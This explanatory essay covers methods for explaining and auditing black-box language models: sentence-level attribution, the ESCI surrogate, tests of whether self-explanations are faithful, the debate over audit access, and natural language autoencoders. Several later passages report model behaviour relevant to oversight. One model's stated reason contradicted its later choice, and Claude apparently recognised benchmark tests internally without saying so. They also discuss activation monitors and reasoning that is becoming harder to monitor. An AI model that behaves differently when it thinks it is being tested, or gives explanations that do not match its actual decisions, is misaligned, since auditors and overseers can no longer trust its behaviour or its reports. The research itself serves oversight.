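Suppose a lender gives a language model the refused applicant's file and has it write the reply. Separate sentences in the file state that the applicant has a steady income, has high debt, missed a payment and prefers email. To find out which sentences matter, an explainer can:

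1. Send the original prompt ten times and keep the replies.
2. Delete or replace one sentence and collect ten more replies.
3. Measure how far the new replies are from the original ones.
4. Subtract the variation that was there anyway, and record the rest as the sentence's importance.
5. Put the sentence back and move on to the next.

One way to do the subtraction is

importance = average distance between the two sets − ½ × (average distance within the first set + average distance within the second)

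If deleting the debt gives an average distance of 0.45 between the sets, and replies within each set differ by 0.20 and 0.24, the importance of the debt is 0.23. Deleting the email preference might give 0.21 between the sets, and 0.20 and 0.22 within them, for an importance of zero. Without subtracting the average difference within the sets, the email preference would appear to matter almost half as much as the debt.

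The result depends on how the explainer measures the distance between texts. "We can offer you a loan" and "We cannot offer you a loan" have nearly the same wording, while two polite refusals may share hardly any words. Someone who cares only about the decision should count refusals. Someone who cares about the whole letter could use a program that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, but such programs sometimes give similar numbers to texts with opposite meanings.

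Deleting a sentence also tests something different from replacing it. Deleting the sentence about debt leaves the prompt with no information on whether the applicant has any, and the model may output a question about it, while replacing the sentence with "The applicant has no debts" gives the model a different fact. Choosing between deletion and replacement is the text equivalent of choosing a baseline for SHAP.

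Deleting one sentence at a time can miss repeated information. If the file mentions the missed payment in two places, deleting either mention changes nothing, just like hiding one value in the "1 OR 1" example. Finding such cases requires deleting sentences in combination, and the number of queries rises quickly. For a prompt of 15 sentences, with ten replies per version of the prompt, single deletions take 160 queries, while every possible combination would take 327,680.

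### A surrogate that judges whether texts belong together

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called ESCI. It trains a surrogate on 20,000 of the black box's prompts and responses, then trains a second network to pick out the prompt sentences that influenced any chosen sentence of a response. After this training, ESCI can explain new responses without querying the black box again.

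The surrogate doesn't write text. It is an energy-based model, which gives each pair of texts a number called its energy, and training pushes the energy down for pairs that belong together. For a real prompt x and response y, the training loss is

loss = −log( h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + sum of h over false pairs) ), where h = exp(−energy / 0.1)

If the real pair has an energy of 0.2 and the one false pair has an energy of 0.5, the real pair gets 95 per cent of the total and the loss is 0.05. If both have the same energy, the real pair gets 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69.

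What the surrogate learns depends on the false pairs. Some combine the real prompt with a reply by a person or another language model, which teaches the surrogate the black box's style. Others hide parts of the prompt and response, then swap in parts from unrelated examples, to teach it which parts go together. Rezaee and colleagues gave the pairs with swapped parts nine times the weight of the style pairs.

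They checked this choice with 500 sets of sentences written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The surrogate had to tell a prompt sentence that led to a given response sentence from one that was only on the same topic. It was right 57.2 per cent of the time when trained on style alone, not much better than guessing. Training on swapped pieces alone raised this to 84.2 per cent, and training on the mixture raised it to 95.4 per cent.

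The second network, the interpreter, gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. Its training minimises

energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(remaining sentences, target) + 0.005 × sum of the weights

The selected sentences should fit the target sentence well, the remaining sentences should fit it badly, and the last term keeps the selection short. The program can also periodically send the black box a prompt containing only the selected sentences and use the reply to update the surrogate. The system has about 181 million parameters, far fewer than the models it explains, and took about 30 hours to train on two modest graphics processors.

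### What the 20,000 queries buy

Rezaee and colleagues compared ESCI with an adapted version of LIME that deletes sentences and measures how much the output degrades. This version of LIME used up to 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

To test faithfulness, they had two open models write short biographies from lists of facts. For each target sentence, they generated a new biography using only the facts a method had selected and scored how strongly it supported the target. They then repeated this using the full list without the selected facts. The gap between the two scores should be large if the method chose the right facts.

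| How the facts were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using text alone | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Ratings by the model that wrote the text | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI comes close to LIME without LIME's repeated queries for each prompt. But asking Gemini to rate the facts worked slightly better than ESCI. If that takes one query per prompt at a similar price, ESCI, which needs 20,000 queries at the start, becomes cheaper only after about 20,000 prompts. Rezaee and colleagues also say that ESCI does better than the models' explanations of themselves. This is true for Llama but not for Gemma, whose ratings of its own text have the largest gap in the table.

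The ranking changes with the measure. When Rezaee and colleagues scored the biographies by similarity of meaning instead, LIME's gap for Llama was 0.301 and ESCI's was 0.023. They prefer the scores in the table because similarity measures reward shared wording. That is reasonable, but the table's scores allow only for support or contradiction, so a biography that only leaves a fact out still gets a score somewhere between the two.

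Word matching, a baseline that ignores the model completely, still achieved more than half of ESCI's gap for Llama and almost four-fifths for Gemma. When a model turns "born in 1950" into a sentence about a birth in 1950, the source is easy to guess from the words alone. A refusal letter is harder to trace, since "we cannot offer you a loan" shares no content words with "missed a payment".

For open-ended questions, Rezaee and colleagues measured how well ESCI agreed with other language models, but this comparison doesn't show which was right. ESCI's top choice had one of Gemini's two highest scores 75 per cent of the time. For an answer about which petrol to put in a Nissan Versa, ESCI gave most of the credit to the question's title, "fuel octane", while Gemini and GPT-4o mini gave none to the title and most to the question itself.

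ESCI's main advantage is that it doesn't query the black box about a new response, but this also limits it to patterns from the responses already collected. It can't detect when the model treats one applicant's file in an unusual way. Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational and say that each surrogate is specific to its task. If a company updated its language model, users would also have to collect new data.

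*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) presents DBSA, a method that applies the idea behind gradients to open-ended text by measuring how much the output changes when one small part of the input changes. The paper argues that Shapley values fit this setting badly, since current attribution methods need answers in a standard format or a known right answer. Unlike ESCI, DBSA works on tokens rather than sentences and uses its queries on the prompt being explained. It therefore suits someone with one important prompt, while ESCI suits someone with thousands of similar ones.

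### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the language model why it gave its answer takes much less computation. The same model then makes the prediction and explains it, so these are no longer separate tasks with separate tools.

The explanation still needs a separate test. A common test is to change the input and check whether the stated reason predicts the new answer. Suppose a language model makes the toy lender's decisions and gives high debt as its reason for refusing the applicant. A reader would wrongly expect the model to refuse someone with a steady income and high debt but no missed payment, as with the refusal notice that gave only this reason. If the stated reason were "high debt together with a missed payment", the reader would predict the decision correctly.

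In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven data sets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without.

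One of the seven data sets consisted of moral dilemmas for a self-driving car. For the other six, the similar cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Earlier tests often inserted random words or used a language model to rewrite the question, which could produce patients with medically inconsistent details.

The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects:

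gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An improvement in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, is a gain of one third, because it is 10 of a possible 30 points. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Gains were largest for predicting diabetes (42.8 per cent) and smallest for the moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent). Larger models gave better explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

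Between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car go straight on and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and gave the plausible explanation that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When a second query swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation.

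Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models generally hide biases, as the model in that example seems to. In the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used relevant features than reporting that they used sensitive ones.

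Random variation in the answers accounts for only part of the failure. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two of the models to work out the best gain any predictor could achieve. For Qwen3-32B, the best possible gain was 77.8 per cent, and the explanations achieved 35.6 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, the best possible gain was 91.0 per cent, and the explanations achieved 34.9 per cent.

### Does the explanation come from inside?

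A plausible explanation might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
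| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, models' own explanations were better than those from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is statistically significant, and it appeared even for Gemma 3, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. But it is small, because another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit.

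The comparison also favoured the models' self-explanations, because the outsider was explaining its own answer and had never queried the model it was standing in for. An explainer that had queried that model on a hundred similar patients might well have done better than either the model or the outsider, so the result doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that self-explanations contain information that input-output behaviour can't supply.

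A language model's explanations of its own answers call for caution because they need not describe the calculation that produced those answers. When a user asks for a reason, the model receives the question and its own answer as text and generates more text to follow them. The result can resemble the reconstructed explanations of the expert-system era, which made a good case for a conclusion after it had been reached. Since a self-explanation is just another output, a user can treat it as a hypothesis about what the model will do next.

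*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such hypotheses by asking the model to edit the input so that its own decision would change, then submitting the edited version. For the refused applicant, a model might delete the debt, and one query would show whether it now grants the loan. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits more closely matched the evidence people considered important. Guiding the model with a rationale in the prompt made the edits smaller and more like human ones, but less likely to change the decision. Users who judge an explanation by how sensible it looks would therefore have preferred the edits that changed the decision less often.

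The result also depends on how the test is run. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which builds the test into training, tells the predictor not to just work out the correct answer, because the model makes mistakes. The two questions also go to the model in separate calls. Otherwise the model could read its earlier reason and stay consistent with it, which would make the reason look more faithful than it was. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* similarly asks people to predict the "robot's" answer rather than give their own opinion.

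### How much access does an auditor need?

The limits of queries matter more to an outside auditor, who may have to certify that a model is safe or doesn't discriminate, than to a user, who can ignore a bad explanation. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them inspect the model's parameters and internal activity and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access gives them the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

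They argue in part that no finite number of queries can rule out a rare failure, such as the one exception among a billion loan applications. They add that queries show only the combined behaviour of a system's parts. If a filter blocks harmful answers, an auditor can't tell whether the model behind it would still produce them. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Training a model further on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had suppressed, but an auditor who can only send prompts can't do that training.

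Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor can use queries to collect conversations in which it doesn't. With white-box access, the auditor could also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to detect whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed because that information was absent, the model couldn't act on it, and this would be stronger evidence against flattery than any number of harmless conversations. But the classifier might fail only because it is poor. If it succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information.

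Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an audit needs at least the ability to query the model. Training data can't replace queries, because the same data can produce many different models. Descriptions of the training procedure or the model's design can't replace them either, because auditors can only learn how the finished model behaves by examining it. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the parameters can also inspect every part.

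They also point to practical advantages. An auditor can test situations that haven't happened yet, reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's design, and avoid exposing trade secrets. The first advantage matters under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, normally using records of past candidates. If the records contain too few people from some group, the auditor needs invented candidates and someone to run the tool on them.

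Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, which shows how much evidence a given claim requires. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 100 randomly chosen applications, resubmits each with only the neighbourhood changed, and finds that no decision changes. If changing the neighbourhood altered the decision for 3 per cent of applicants, the chance of finding no such case would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The result is good evidence against an effect on more than 3 per cent of applicants, but provides little evidence against an effect on 1 per cent. Ruling out the smaller effect with the same confidence takes about 300 applications.

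The law then has to specify who has the burden of proof. A lender with 100 clean results passes if it is presumed to comply, but not if it has to prove that fewer than 1 per cent are affected.

The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest, because query access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more than queries. They disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much more access to ask for as a rule. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because no standard audit could be tailored to every system.

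To protect developers' secrets, Casper and colleagues propose arrangements in which the parameters never leave the developer's computers. Auditors could run their tools on the model's internals through a special interface, or work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would protect any secrets the auditors still learned. Since these arrangements would place some burden on developers, few are likely to offer them without a legal requirement.

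### Do tools that read the internals do better?

Access to a model's token probabilities or gradients has so far made little difference in tracing a sentence back to the prompt. Rezaee and colleagues gave another version of LIME the probabilities that Llama assigned to each token, and its gap rose only from 0.131 to 0.149. On Gemma, a version of SHAP that uses the model's gradients had a gap of 0.160, while ESCI reached 0.228 from text alone.

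Internals are more promising for finding things that a model doesn't write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation close to the original. After training, they recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

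Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better than the baselines, even without access to the data that had caused the fault. But without that data they succeeded only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary of the work.

The tool's findings also raise a difficulty for audits by query. Its descriptions indicated that Claude was treating the situation as a test in 26 per cent of the problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations, and Claude often didn't say so in its replies. If a model may recognise an audit, the results can't be assumed to match how it behaves in practice, although Cen and Alur write that black-box audits guarantee this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't directly verify the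 descriptions, but signs that Claude suspected a test became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the tool works.

The tool's descriptions can be false. For example, it might report that a text about a historical dynasty names a particular king when the text doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and they put more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

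*How robust are natural language autoencoders* repeated the training on a small open model, but started with entirely implausible descriptions. The tool still learned to rebuild the activations almost as accurately as before, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. A description can therefore be false even when the activations can be rebuilt well from it, much as a surrogate can have high fidelity while using different features from the black box.

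Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work and towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. This research includes monitors that inspect activations directly, and Lindsey writes that it is increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate them as well as deploy them. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

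Lindsey considers this urgent because reading a model's outputs may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mayne and colleagues tested older models, so their fairly encouraging results may not apply to these. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are still poorly understood.

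One Anthropic investigation used all three kinds of access. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. The translated activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained this, so the researchers replaced the word with "champagne", but the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found the likely cause, which was prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.
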